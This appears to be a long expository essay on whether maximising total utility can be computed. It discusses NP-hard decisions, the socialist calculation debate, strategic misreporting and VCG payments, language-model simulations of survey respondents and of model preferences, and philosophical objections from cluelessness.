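Camara describes a method for finding the best option that takes one minute on 99% of inputs and a year, its worst-case time, on the other 1%. Someone who stopped it after a minute, and picked any reasonable option if it hadn't finished, would choose the best option 99% of the time. Camara suggests that such a method should perhaps count as rational even though it doesn't maximise any utility function.

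Some NP-hard problems are also easy when the numbers are small. Suppose Ana and Ben want to split 60 goods evenly, and each good is worth a whole number of points up to 1,000. A program can add the goods one at a time and keep a list of the totals one person could have, instead of listing all 2⁶⁰ divisions. There are at most about 60,000 totals, so this takes a few million steps. The problem becomes hard only if the values have many digits, and people's utilities are rarely known that precisely.

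For other problems we can guarantee a reasonable result without finding the best one. Suppose everybody has diminishing returns, meaning that a good adds less to a person's utility the more she already has, and that no good ever makes anyone worse off. If we hand out the goods one at a time, each to whoever gains most from it at that point, total utility will be at least half of the maximum possible.

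To see why, suppose Ana gains 5 points from a good that the best division would have given to Ben. Ben loses at most 5 points by not getting it, because he would have gained no more from it than Ana did. The other goods Ana was going to get may now be worth less to her, but by at most 5 points in total. Each gain of 5 therefore reduces what we could have achieved by at most 10. The actual loss may be much smaller, as it was for the investor.

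The café owners don't have diminishing returns, because they gain nothing from a set of corridors until the last one is added. For problems like theirs, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed share of the best total unless P = NP. A council that wants a guarantee therefore has to know what kind of preferences people have, as well as how strong they are.

It is hard to say how often real decisions are difficult, because nobody has a representative sample of the decisions that people and governments face. People also make some decisions difficult on purpose. In another of Camara's examples, a holding company offers an investor a share in its delivery businesses and says that profits will be high if a route of a certain length exists between a long list of towns. She can only accept or refuse, but to know which is better, she would have to solve the travelling salesman problem, which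 is NP-hard. A method that works on almost every ordinary offer could still fail here, because the company has deliberately chosen a hard case.

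## Whether computers and data could do the calculation

Before electronic computers existed, economists were already arguing about whether a government could do this kind of calculation. The socialist calculation debate began with the question of whether a state that owned every factory could decide what the factories should make. Most of the debate is therefore about production, but it covers nearly every obstacle a government would face in trying to maximise its citizens' total utility by computer.

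### The debate over central planning

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Mises argued that a socialist state could not work out the cheapest way to produce anything. He accepted that officials could decide what to aim for, since they can easily say whether they would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil. The difficulty was choosing the means. A new railway makes transport cheaper but uses up iron, coal and labour, and officials can only tell whether it is worth building if they can express all of these in one unit. In a market economy, prices provide that unit. If the state owns all the iron and coal, nobody buys or sells them, so Mises concluded that they would have no meaningful prices.

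He didn't think utility could replace money as the unit, because people can rank goods but can't measure how much they value them. He also admitted that money leaves things out. Someone planning a waterworks can count the tourists it will drive away, but not the beauty of the waterfall it will spoil.

In 1908 the economist Enrico Barone described the equations that a planned economy would have to satisfy. He thought that solving them was possible in principle but far too much work. In the 1930s Oskar Lange proposed that planners could instead announce a price for every good, then raise it if there was a shortage and lower it if there was a surplus, until supply matched demand for every good. By 1967 Lange thought computers had made this trial and error unnecessary, because they could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic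 age, though he accepted that some problems might be too large for any computer.

### How long a plan would take

Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, give actual estimates. Their planners measure the cost of a product by the labour it takes, including the labour that went into its materials. Suppose a ton of coal takes one hour of labour and half a ton of steel, and a ton of steel takes two hours of labour and 0.4 tons of coal. The total labour costs c and s must then satisfy

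c = 1 + 0.5s

s = 2 + 0.4c

so coal costs 2.5 hours and steel costs 3. We can also find these numbers by improving a guess. If we start with the direct labour, 1 and 2, and put those numbers into the right-hand sides, we get 2 and 2.4. Doing it again gives 2.2 and 2.8, and each further round brings us closer to 2.5 and 3.

The Soviet economy had around ten million products, and so ten million equations. For a supercomputer of the mid-1980s, Cottrell and Cockshott estimate these running times:

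| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Solve the equations exactly by the standard method | 1.5 million years |
| Improve a guess twenty times | 3 years |
| Improve a guess twenty times, skipping materials that a product doesn't use | 17 minutes |

The last row assumes that each product directly uses about 100 others. The computer is the same in all three rows, so the improvement comes entirely from better algorithms. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* also describes a method for constructing a balanced plan. Its running time grows as N log N, where N is the complexity of the economy, so planning for an economy twice as complex would take only slightly more than twice as long.

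A plan is balanced if, for example, the mines produce as much coal as the steelworks need. Many plans are balanced, and finding the best one takes longer than finding just any of them. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, considers planners who want to maximise a weighted sum of everything the economy produces. With the fastest known general methods, the time needed to find the best plan grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities the planners have to choose, so a thousand times as many quantities take about 30 billion times as long.

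Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could choose 12 million quantities in one second, one for each product in the Soviet Union of 1983. But a winter coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so the planners need a separate quantity for each place. With a thousand places, the calculation would take about a thousand years. Accepting a slightly worse plan would save little time, because the allowed error affects the time only logarithmically. Fixed costs make the problem even harder. Each flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk has a minimum cost however little it carries, and no general method can handle such costs quickly.

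The planners could save time by dividing the economy into small parts and ignoring most of the connections between them. Shalizi points out that each part would then be much like a firm, and the mismatches between parts would be much like the disorder of a market. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), he calls these difficulties a matter of "complexity, not computability". Planning works for problems of limited scope, and faster computers will widen that scope.

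### Maximising total utility directly

The planners discussed so far maximise output or save labour. In 2013 the economist Lucas Engelhardt asked how long it would take to calculate the distribution of a fixed stock of goods that would maximise total utility, if the planners already knew everybody's utility function. He estimated that the 500 fastest supercomputers together would need over ten quintillion years for six billion people and 80,000 goods. Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, replied that a better method would take about five minutes.

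Cottrell's method moves each good from people who would gain less from having more of it to people who would gain more. Suppose Ana and Ben share ten loaves. When Ana has *a* loaves, more bread adds to her utility at a rate of 10 − *a* per loaf. When Ben has *b* loaves, more bread adds to his at a rate of 6 − *b*. If they have five each, these rates are 5 and 1, so the method moves bread from Ben to Ana. When she has seven and he has three, both rates are 3, and moving more bread would not raise their total utility. The answer depends on the exchange rate between their utilities. If we double all of Ben's utilities, the best division gives Ana six loaves and Ben four.

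Cwik and Engelhardt (2023) object in *Revisiting the Computation Problem* that Cottrell's version considers each good separately, although a baseball bat is more useful to someone who also has a ball. They let every product affect the value of every other. They also use 373 million products, about as many as Amazon sells, and 8.2 billion people and businesses. They calculate that a computer doing a quintillion operations a second would need 108,529 years to finish the calculation.

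That figure depends heavily on the assumption that every product interacts with every other. A bat affects the value of a ball but hardly affects the value of a bottle of shampoo. If each product interacted with only 100 others, the same reasoning would give about eleven days, although some patterns of interaction would still make the best distribution hard to find. But the planners would then need about 3 × 10²⁰ numbers to describe the interactions, each a fact about somebody's tastes. Cottrell calls it "absurd" to suppose that planners could know everyone's utility function, or that people could fully know their own.

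Faster machines and better algorithms therefore reduce search time, but it remains an obstacle. They help greatly when each decision affects only a few others, but very little when the number of steps grows exponentially, as it did for the council with its packages of projects.

### Collecting the knowledge and choosing the goal

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought the main problem was that nobody has all the information the equations need, rather than the difficulty of solving them. A shipper may earn a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent by knowing about opportunities that last a few days. Statisticians have to ignore differences of place, date and quality to add things up, and these are often the differences that matter. Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to put it into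 words.

Hayek argued that prices let people benefit from what others know. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know about the mine.

Cockshott (1996) argues in *Hayek and planning* that markets don't save information, and that a planned economy would have to transmit substantially less of it than a market economy does. He may be right about the number of messages, since firms exchange many orders, quotes and invoices. But sending fewer messages doesn't help planners obtain knowledge that nobody has written down.

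Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig revisit Hayek's question in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They argue that AI could turn some local and tacit knowledge into data and process much more of it in one place, which would weaken two of the usual reasons for leaving decisions to people on the spot. This seems right for Hayek's steamers, because sensors and booking records can show which ships have room. The argument is less clear for knowledge that people acquire only because they expect to profit from it, since a shipper who gained nothing from finding an empty hold might stop looking for one.

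Planners with perfect knowledge of ships and mines would still have to decide what to maximise. Shalizi's planners have to decide how many towels are worth one nappy, and do the same for millions of other goods. Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who developed this kind of planning, avoided the question by assuming that somebody had already fixed the proportions, such as three nappies for every towel, and maximising production in those proportions, but somebody still has to choose them. Citizens could vote on summaries of rival plans, but officials would have to fill in the details, and Shalizi points out that those details depend on values as much as the summaries do.

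A market also implicitly weights people's wants, because it responds to them only as far as people can pay. Cottrell and Cockshott would still use a market for consumer goods. Workers would receive certificates for the hours they worked, and planners would produce more of any good whose price rose above its labour cost. The planners would not need to calculate anyone's utility, and Cottrell and Cockshott call constructing a social utility function "notoriously difficult if not chimerical".

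### People who misreport

Planners who ask people for information may get false answers. A factory manager can ask for more coal than she needs, and a citizen can exaggerate how much she wants a library. If a council adds up the utilities that people report, anyone can get her way by reporting a large enough number.

Asking only for rankings doesn't solve this. In the earlier example of a council that awarded points for first and second places, the two voters who favoured the library could make it beat the park by ranking the pool above the park, even if they liked the pool least.

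Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that under nearly every voting rule, some voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks one winner from any set of rankings, without using chance, and under which at least three options can win. The only exceptions are dictatorships, which always pick one particular voter's favourite.

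The theorem shows that such opportunities exist, but not that they are common or that voters will notice them. It also doesn't apply if we know enough about people's preferences. Suppose three people want to spend £2 million, £5 million and £9 million on the park, and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal. If the council chooses the middle figure, nobody gains by lying. The person who wants £9 million could claim to want £20 million, but the middle figure would still be £5 million.

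#### Charging people for their influence

Another way to get honest answers is to make people pay for changing the result. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed this method between 1961 and 1973. Each person reports what every option is worth to her in money, and the council chooses the option with the highest total. Each person i then pays

pᵢ = (the highest total the others could have had without i) − (the others' total from the chosen option)

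Suppose a library is worth £60 to Ana and nothing to Ben, and a park is worth £40 to Ben and nothing to Ana. The council builds the library. Without Ana, it would have built the park, which is worth £40 to Ben, so Ana pays £40. Ben pays nothing, because the council would have built the library without him.

Ana ends up £20 better off, and neither she nor Ben can gain by lying. If she claimed that the library was worth £1,000 to her, she would pay the same amount, and if she claimed that it was worth less than £40, she would lose the library. Ben could get the park by claiming that it was worth £61 to him, but he would then have to pay £60 for something worth £40 to him.

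This works because the payment makes each person's interests match the council's aim. After paying, Ana is left with her own value from the chosen option plus Ben's, minus an amount she can't affect. She therefore wants the council to choose the option with the highest true total, which it will do if she and Ben both tell the truth.

The method has serious limits:

- It measures value in money. If Ben is poor, his £40 may represent a bigger gain in well-being than Ana's £60. With the *Green Book*'s weight of 2.46 for someone with half the reference income, his £40 would count as about £98, and the council should build the park. The council could include such weights and adjust the payments, but it would have to choose the weights first.
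- The council can't simply give the payments back. If Ben received whatever Ana paid, he could claim that the park was worth £59 to him. Ana would still get the library, and he would get £59 instead of £40.
- Groups can cheat. Suppose the park is worth only £10 each to Ben and Cleo, but both claim that it is worth £100. The council builds it, and neither of them pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have been enough.
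- The council has to find the best option exactly. If it uses a fast method that finds only a fairly good one, some people may be able to improve their own results by lying.

Data about what people do may be harder to falsify than answers to a survey, but people can change their behaviour once they know how a government will use the data. If a council decided where to build libraries by tracking who bought books, a family that wanted a library nearby could buy more books.

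### Simulated respondents

Researchers can now ask a language model to predict what people would say they want, instead of asking them directly. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript and had it predict how that person would answer a set of questions. The participants answered the same questions themselves, twice, two weeks apart.

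In the work's original version, the simulations reproduced answers to the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey, 85% as well as people reproduced their own. A revised version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives several baselines:

| Source of the answers | Share that match the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
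| Model given demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model given both, and trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The baselines make the original 85% look less impressive. In the revised version, the model with the interview alone scores 87% by the same measure, but giving everybody the most common answer would score 75%. With both the interview and the survey answers, the model's score is about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to the score set by the person's own consistency. A conventional statistical method does about as well, with 72.6%, although it needs other people's answers to the same questions.

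A simulation can also predict most individuals correctly and still misrepresent the population. If 60% of a town wants a library, a model that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 60% of the time but makes the town look unanimous. Park and colleagues found similar distortions, including simulated people who differed too little from one another and attitudes that matched political ideology too closely. Using the interviews and survey answers together cut most of these distortions by about half.

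The interview and survey answers didn't help the model predict choices about real money. The participants played five games, including one in which a person decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. The model's average error was 0.27 with only demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, compared with 0.21 for people's own second attempts. The simulated people also stayed too close to whatever choice would earn the most money. This is a bad sign for inferring utilities, because paid choices are closer than political opinions to what a utility function is meant to describe.

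Other researchers have found weaker results with "digital twins", which are simulations of particular people based on detailed data about them. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported 19 experiments that compared Americans with their digital twins on 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2. The detailed data helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of exact answers or of the population's average. The twins worked better for people who were more educated, richer and politically moderate.

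Predicting how groups answer may be easier. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that does this without individual interviews. The paper measures error as roughly the share of predicted answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. For new questions from familiar kinds of survey, the system's error was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model and 5.6% for using the national figure, so most of the accuracy came from knowing how the country as a whole answers. On another set of new questions, the system's error was 4.7%, while two comparison systems that run on a provider's servers had errors of 3.7% and 3.3%.

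These tools do reduce the number of questions people have to answer. Someone choosing from 59,049 possible jobs can't value them all, but a model that usually predicted her preferences correctly could produce a shortlist for her to check. Letting the model make the final choice would be riskier, because its errors could easily be larger than the differences between the best few jobs.

### Whether predicting answers reveals utilities

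We could ask a perfect simulation of a person about as many gambles as we liked. If its answers satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they would determine the person's utility function, except for its zero point and unit.

But a perfect simulation would also copy her inconsistencies. A simulated student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment would choose the safe bet and then set a higher price on the long shot, as the real one did. We would still have to decide whether her choice or her price showed what she wanted. Better prediction also wouldn't help us separate her aims from her mistakes, since any behaviour fits any aims given suitable mistakes.

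Interviews may also reveal aims that people's behavior doesn't show. A woman who forgets her umbrella every morning might tell an interviewer that she hates getting wet, which no record of her walks would show. To use her answer, we have to assume that what she says about her aims is more reliable than what she does. That assumption is sensible in her case, but more doubtful for someone who says she wants to give more to charity and never does.

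Even with perfect simulations of Ana and Ben, we wouldn't know the exchange rate between their utilities, because the simulations would only give us more answers of the kind that can't reveal it.

### Models that seem to have preferences

A language model may have preferences, or at least tendencies that look like preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, then fitted a utility to each outcome using a statistical model of noisy choices similar to Bradley–Terry. Larger models gave more consistent answers, with fewer cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a single utility function predicted their answers better.

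The fitted functions also implied exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of N units of a good, such as N lives saved in a particular country, has the form a ln N + b. If the utility is ln N for one country and ln N + 2.3 for another, then one life in the second country is worth as much as ten in the first. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, they found an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life.

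It isn't clear that GPT-4o valued lives in this way, because the models had to choose one of the two outcomes. Later in 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the apparent ranking largely disappeared when GPT-4o could also answer that it had no preference. The method may therefore have turned slight tendencies into what looked like strong views. A consistent tendency to give one answer over another is enough to fit a utility function, even if the model wouldn't act on it in any other situation.

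Even a slight tendency could matter when simulating a population. When a model lacks information about how a person would answer, it may fill the gap in much the same way for everybody. Unrelated errors in a thousand simulated answers would mostly cancel out in the average, but if the model errs in the same direction every time, the average will be off in that direction too, and simulating a million people wouldn't correct it.

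### Choosing statements that represent people

Some researchers use language models to combine people's opinions without constructing a single utility function. Sara Fish and colleagues call their version generative social choice. Ordinary voting rules choose from a fixed list of options, but a language model can write new options after reading people's opinions.

Suppose we want five statements to represent the views of 100 people, so that each statement speaks for 20 of them. The basic method goes like this:

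1. The model looks for a statement that some group of 20 would all rate highly. It tries to make the lowest rating in that group as high as possible.
2. The 20 people who would rate the statement highest are assigned to it and leave the pool.
3. The model repeats this with the remaining people until there are five statements.

If the model carried out these steps perfectly, no 20 people could complain that another statement would have satisfied each of them more than any of them was satisfied by their own. Real models only approximate these steps, so Fish and colleagues also tested the method in a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Of 100 participants, 93 felt that the five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly".

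This could help a council understand a large number of written comments, and it spares people from rating thousands of possible statements. But the council would still have to make the decision, because one of the five statements might call for a library and another for a pool when the town can afford only one.

The method also compares people, since it assumes that the same rating means the same level of satisfaction for everyone. This assumption is fairly harmless for a set of statements, but it would matter more if the council used the ratings to decide whether Ana's library was worth more than Ben's park. A language model's answers could imply an exchange rate between the two, as GPT-4o's did between American and Japanese lives, but the council would still need a reason to accept it.

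## Whether utilitarianism needs the calculation

Some critics of utilitarianism see the missing exchange rates and the endless searches as reasons to reject the theory. Mulgan (2007), in *Practicality*, sets out their objection in four steps, roughly as follows:

1. Utilitarianism tells us to maximise human happiness.
2. If we don't know what would maximise it, we therefore don't know what the theory tells us to do.
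3. We have no idea what would maximise it.
4. So we have no idea what the theory tells us to do.

Whether step 2 holds depends on the version of utilitarianism. In a variation on one of Mulgan's examples, a woman has to press one of two buttons, and a computer then picks a random number from 1 to 100. Button X kills an innocent man if the number is 100, and button Y kills him if it is anything else. She presses X, the number is 100, and he dies. In versions where the right act is the one with the best actual results, she did the wrong thing and had no way of knowing it. In versions where the right act is the one with the best expected results, she did the right thing and knew it, although she didn't know which button would turn out better.

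Judging by expected results therefore blocks step 2 only for people who have the probabilities and utilities. The woman needed very few of them, but a council choosing between a library and a park needs many more.

### A standard or a procedure

Utilitarians can also reply that their theory is a standard for what makes an act right, not a procedure for making decisions. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argues that many practical objections fail because they confuse the two.

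Bales describes several of these objections. Someone who stops to compare the benefits of saving a drowning man with those of doing something else has in effect decided to let him drown. If every possible act needs a calculation, she must also work out whether to take one step to the left or two. Requiring a calculation also leads to a regress. If she is choosing between A and B, calculating which is better is a third act, C, which takes time and has consequences of its own, so she should first consider whether to do C. But considering that is a fourth act, D, and so on.

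Utilitarians often say that a person can follow rules of thumb, such as keeping promises. Critics respond that she would still have to work out whether to follow the rule in each case, which restarts the regress of calculating whether to calculate. But the regress starts only if utilitarianism requires a calculation before every act. If rescuing a man has the best results, it is right even if the rescuer never calculated them.

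*Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality* (Railton 1984) develops this idea for consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their consequences. According to objective consequentialism, an act is right if it would in fact do the most good of all the acts available. According to subjective consequentialism, people should decide by trying to work out which act that is. One can accept the first and reject the second, because trying to work it out sometimes makes things worse. In one of Railton's examples, a timid employee will lose his nerve if he stops to think about whether to ask for a raise.

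Railton accepts that even the best habits will sometimes lead to wrong acts. Suppose a lifeguard who dives in at once acts rightly in 95 emergencies out of 100, and one who stops to think acts rightly in 60. Diving in at once is probably the better habit, even though it leads to five wrong acts, because nobody can learn to pause in exactly the cases where pausing would help. But diving in might not be the better habit if one of those five mistakes were disastrous.

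A harder case is Juan, who normally sees his wife Linda every other week. One week she seems low, so he buys an extra ticket to visit her. He knows the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says Juan acts wrongly but may still have the best character available to him, because a less devoted Juan might become cynical and do less good over his life.

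The decision theorist James Joyce makes a similar claim about expected utility, which Lopez-Wild quotes: "No sensible person should ever propose expected utility maximization as a decision procedure." This claim is easier to defend than the utilitarian one. Joyce asks only that a person's beliefs and desires be consistent enough for an outsider to represent her as maximising expected utility, and she can meet that standard whatever her desires are. A utilitarian also has to be right about which option does the most good, which consistency does not guarantee.

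#### A standard that nobody can apply

The obvious reply is that a standard can't guide anyone if nobody can apply it. A beginner at chess is physically able to make the moves that would beat the world champion, but telling her to make them doesn't help her. For this reason, Mason argues that a moral theory's demands must be limited by more than what a person could possibly bring about. Our actions have effects centuries from now, but Mason finds it very odd to say that those effects define what is right.

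Railton answers that objective consequentialism does set a definite standard, and that which ways of making decisions best meet it is an empirical question. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity terribly unless people think like followers of Kant, who judged acts by principle rather than results. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and even to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton thinks this wouldn't make their theory false, because a theory can be true even if people shouldn't believe it.

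This is a good defence of the theory's truth, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants advice, because answering the empirical question requires some of the same missing numbers. We can compare two ways of training lifeguards by counting the people who drown, but to compare a habit of helping neighbours first with a habit of giving wherever money goes furthest, we need to know how much each kind of help is worth to its recipients.

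The distinction makes the calculation much more manageable, though it doesn't remove it. We can judge a habit once instead of judging thousands of acts, and we can learn from the many people who have already tried that habit. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend making moral decisions mostly by rules. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls a view that separates the procedure from the standard "indirect utilitarianism". Bentham would probably have been comfortable with this view, since he never expected people to use his calculus before every moral judgement.

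### When a rough comparison is enough

Step 3 of the objection, that we have no idea what would maximise happiness, is an exaggeration. We often know that one option is better than another without knowing how good either is. The philosopher Fred Feldman assumed that we have to estimate the expected value of each act before we can compare acts. Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* (2016) that this is unnecessary.

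Suppose a dispatcher has one ambulance and two callers. One has a relative who has stopped breathing, and the other has sprained her wrist. The full value of each option includes everything else that happens in the world, which we can call E. If the ambulance adds *a* by going to the first address or *b* by going to the second, the difference between the options is

(E + a) − (E + b) = a − b

and the dispatcher can ignore E. Suppose *a* is somewhere between 10 and 40 years of healthy life, and *b* is at most 0.01. The first address is then the better choice for every value in the range. It would remain so unless a year for the person with the sprained wrist counted more than 1,000 times as much as a year for the other patient. Sen's Nero was a similar case, since no reasonable exchange rate could have justified the fire.

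Rough comparisons fail in at least three kinds of case:

- The ranges overlap. If a hip surgery programme would add between 200 and 400 healthy years and a depression programme would add between 150 and 500, we can't tell which is better.
- Many people have a little to gain and a few have a lot. If a day's headache is a hundred-thousandth as bad as a death, preventing a million headaches does as much good as preventing ten deaths. If it is a ten-millionth as bad, preventing them does only a tenth as much good as preventing one.
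- There are too many options. The dispatcher knows that the first address is better than the second, but a council with sixty projects can rule out thousands of bad packages without ever finding the best one.

The last problem matters more for utilitarians who say that only the best option is right. A utilitarian who says that an act is better the more happiness it produces can use every comparison she has, even if she never finds the best act.

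### Effects that nobody can foresee

The dispatcher ignored E because she assumed the rest of the world would be the same whichever address she chose. In the long run it won't be, and she wouldn't know how it would differ even if she knew the exact utility of every possible outcome.

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman based an objection to consequentialism on our inability to predict most of the consequences of our acts. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), the argument begins with acts that affect who will exist, which usually have enormous consequences that we can't predict. Many of the most important moral choices are of this kind, and a very large number of trivial acts help to bring such acts about. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.

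Greaves gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and that child and its descendants do different things throughout their lives.

The number of people affected grows over time, which counts against the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's suggestion that these effects fade like ripples on a pond. The good and bad effects also rarely cancel out exactly. Suppose helping the lady does 1 unit of good and also has a million independent side effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit. The total of the side effects will be, on average, about 800 units away from zero, so the chance that helping turns out better than not helping is only about 50.04%.

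Yet the expected benefit of helping is still exactly 1 unit, because the side effects cancel out in expectation, even though the actual ones don't. For every story in which helping the lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. If each story has a probability of q and the dictator would do D units of harm, the two change the expected benefit of helping by −qD + qD = 0. A utilitarian who judges acts by their expected results can therefore ignore such side effects.

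This reply relies on a principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it leads to contradictions. For example, if we know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, we might give "red" and "not red" a probability of ½ each, or we might list ten colours and give red a probability of 1/10.

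Greaves responds that this only shows the principle has exceptions. Nearly everyone uses it for a coin they know nothing about, and medical statisticians rely on something similar when they interpret trials. The principle also seems to suit the case of the old lady better than that of the book, because the two dictator stories are mirror images. This seems right only if they mirror each other exactly, and *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves can't separate such easy cases from the harder ones.

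### Reasons that point both ways

Cases are harder when we have some reason to think one act's indirect effects will be much better than another's, some reason to think they will be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, as opposed to the simple cluelessness of the old lady's case.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives away insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators ranked it highly by estimating how many young children the nets would save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we have no reason to give them equal weight.

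Suppose a donation does 1 unit of direct good, and its effect on population will do either 10 units of good, with probability p, or 10 units of harm. Its expected benefit is

1 + 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 9

which is positive only if p is above 0.45. If the evidence doesn't allow us to say more than that p is between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected benefit could be anything from −3 to 5.

One response is to pick a probability and get on with it. Greaves takes this seriously, but also explores the idea that a rational person should keep the whole range. We then need a rule for acting on it:

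| Rule | Whether she may donate | Whether she may keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| An act is permissible unless some alternative is better for every probability in the range | Yes | Yes |
| An act is permissible only if no alternative is better for any probability in the range | No | No |
| An act is definitely permissible or impermissible only if the whole range agrees | Unsettled | Unsettled |

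Greaves thinks the last rule is the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable. If both acts were simply permissible, the donor could toss a coin, as she would to choose between two identical loaves of bread.

However, Greaves points out that everyday decisions have the same structure. Someone choosing a degree, or deciding whether to have children, has good arguments on both sides and no standard way to weigh them. Most people use their judgement and don't feel paralysed. Greaves thinks being paralysed by every such choice would be close to a mental illness. She leaves open whether donors who feel paralysed are overreacting too, or whether something other than this structure explains their discomfort.

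### Outcomes nobody has thought of

A range of probabilities still requires a list of things that might happen. An official in 1800 deciding whether to subsidise coal mines could not have put any probability on global warming, because nobody had thought of it. This problem is called unawareness.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that our unawareness of some possible outcomes makes ordinary expected value unsuitable for people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone. We can't calculate an average over outcomes that we can't conceive of, and DiGiovanni doubts that our intuitions account for them precisely enough. Even a form of expected value designed to include them would be too imprecise to rank one strategy above another. In a summary of the argument, also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni concludes that we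 have no justified impartial preference between any two actions, but adds that our actions may still matter because the conclusion is only about impartial altruism.

People still dispute the argument. In August 2026, an online forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources, held an essay competition for replies to it (EA Forum, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026).

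The conclusion is hard to accept in the dispatcher's case, because it implies that, from an impartial point of view, she has no more reason to send the ambulance to the person who can't breathe than to the one with the sprained wrist. One could resist it by treating unimagined outcomes the same way as the dictator stories, as equally likely to follow from either choice. That seems reasonable for the ambulance, but less so for coal in 1800, because changing how a whole country gets its energy seems likely to have some large systematic effect that nobody has considered. Perhaps the argument is right about large, unprecedented policies and wrong about ambulances, but it is hard to say where the line would fall.

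A utilitarian could also accept all of this and keep the theory. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares the problem to scepticism about the outside world. Our inability to tell which acts are right doesn't show that consequentialism is false, just as being unable to prove that the outside world exists wouldn't show that it doesn't. Williamson (2022), in *On Cluelessness*, also argues against rejecting theories because they fail to guide action, and suggests treating cluelessness as a problem about knowledge. The comparison with scepticism works only if a moral theory just has to be true. People normally also want ethics to tell them what to do, which they don't expect from a theory of the physical world.

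### What other moral theories need

Few people think that welfare doesn't matter at all. Greaves notes that any plausible moral theory will give some weight to good and bad consequences, so other theories face cluelessness too. They also need many of the same numbers, and often additional ones:

| View | Needs to compare different people's gains and losses | Additional unknown parameter |
|---|---|---|
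| Utilitarianism | Always | None |
| Extra weight for people who are worse off | Always | How much extra weight |
| Permission to favour one's own projects | When deciding whether a sacrifice is too large to require | How much more one's own interests may count |
| Duties, plus a duty to help others | When the other duties leave a choice | How large a benefit justifies breaking a duty |
| Absolute prohibitions and no duty to help | Never | None, but it needs a complete list of prohibited acts |

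Most people who believe in keeping promises would break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a life, but not to spare a stranger a ten-minute wait. Some benefit between these two is just large enough to justify breaking the promise. A utilitarian doesn't need to set that threshold separately, because she thinks a broken promise matters only through its effects on people's welfare.

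Only the view in the last row avoids comparing people's gains and losses altogether, and it does so by leaving open which caller should get the ambulance. Even its prohibitions may depend on predictions. If it forbids causing anyone's death, then driving to the shops may be wrong, because delaying other drivers will change who is born and probably lead to a death that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Its defenders would presumably limit the prohibition to deaths that the driver intends or can foresee, but a utilitarian who judges acts by their expected results makes a similar distinction.

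Some of the objection does apply especially to utilitarianism. A utilitarian who insists on the *best* outcome has to compare every option, while someone whose duty is to give a reasonable amount to charity can stop once she has found a good option. Utilitarians also have no other reasons to use when they can't compare welfare. Suppose a donor can't tell whether the hip programme or the depression programme would do more good, but she has promised the money to the hip programme. Someone who thinks promises matter in themselves has a reason to keep this one. A utilitarian has to ask how keeping it would affect people's welfare, and if she can't estimate that either, her theory gives her no reason to prefer either programme.
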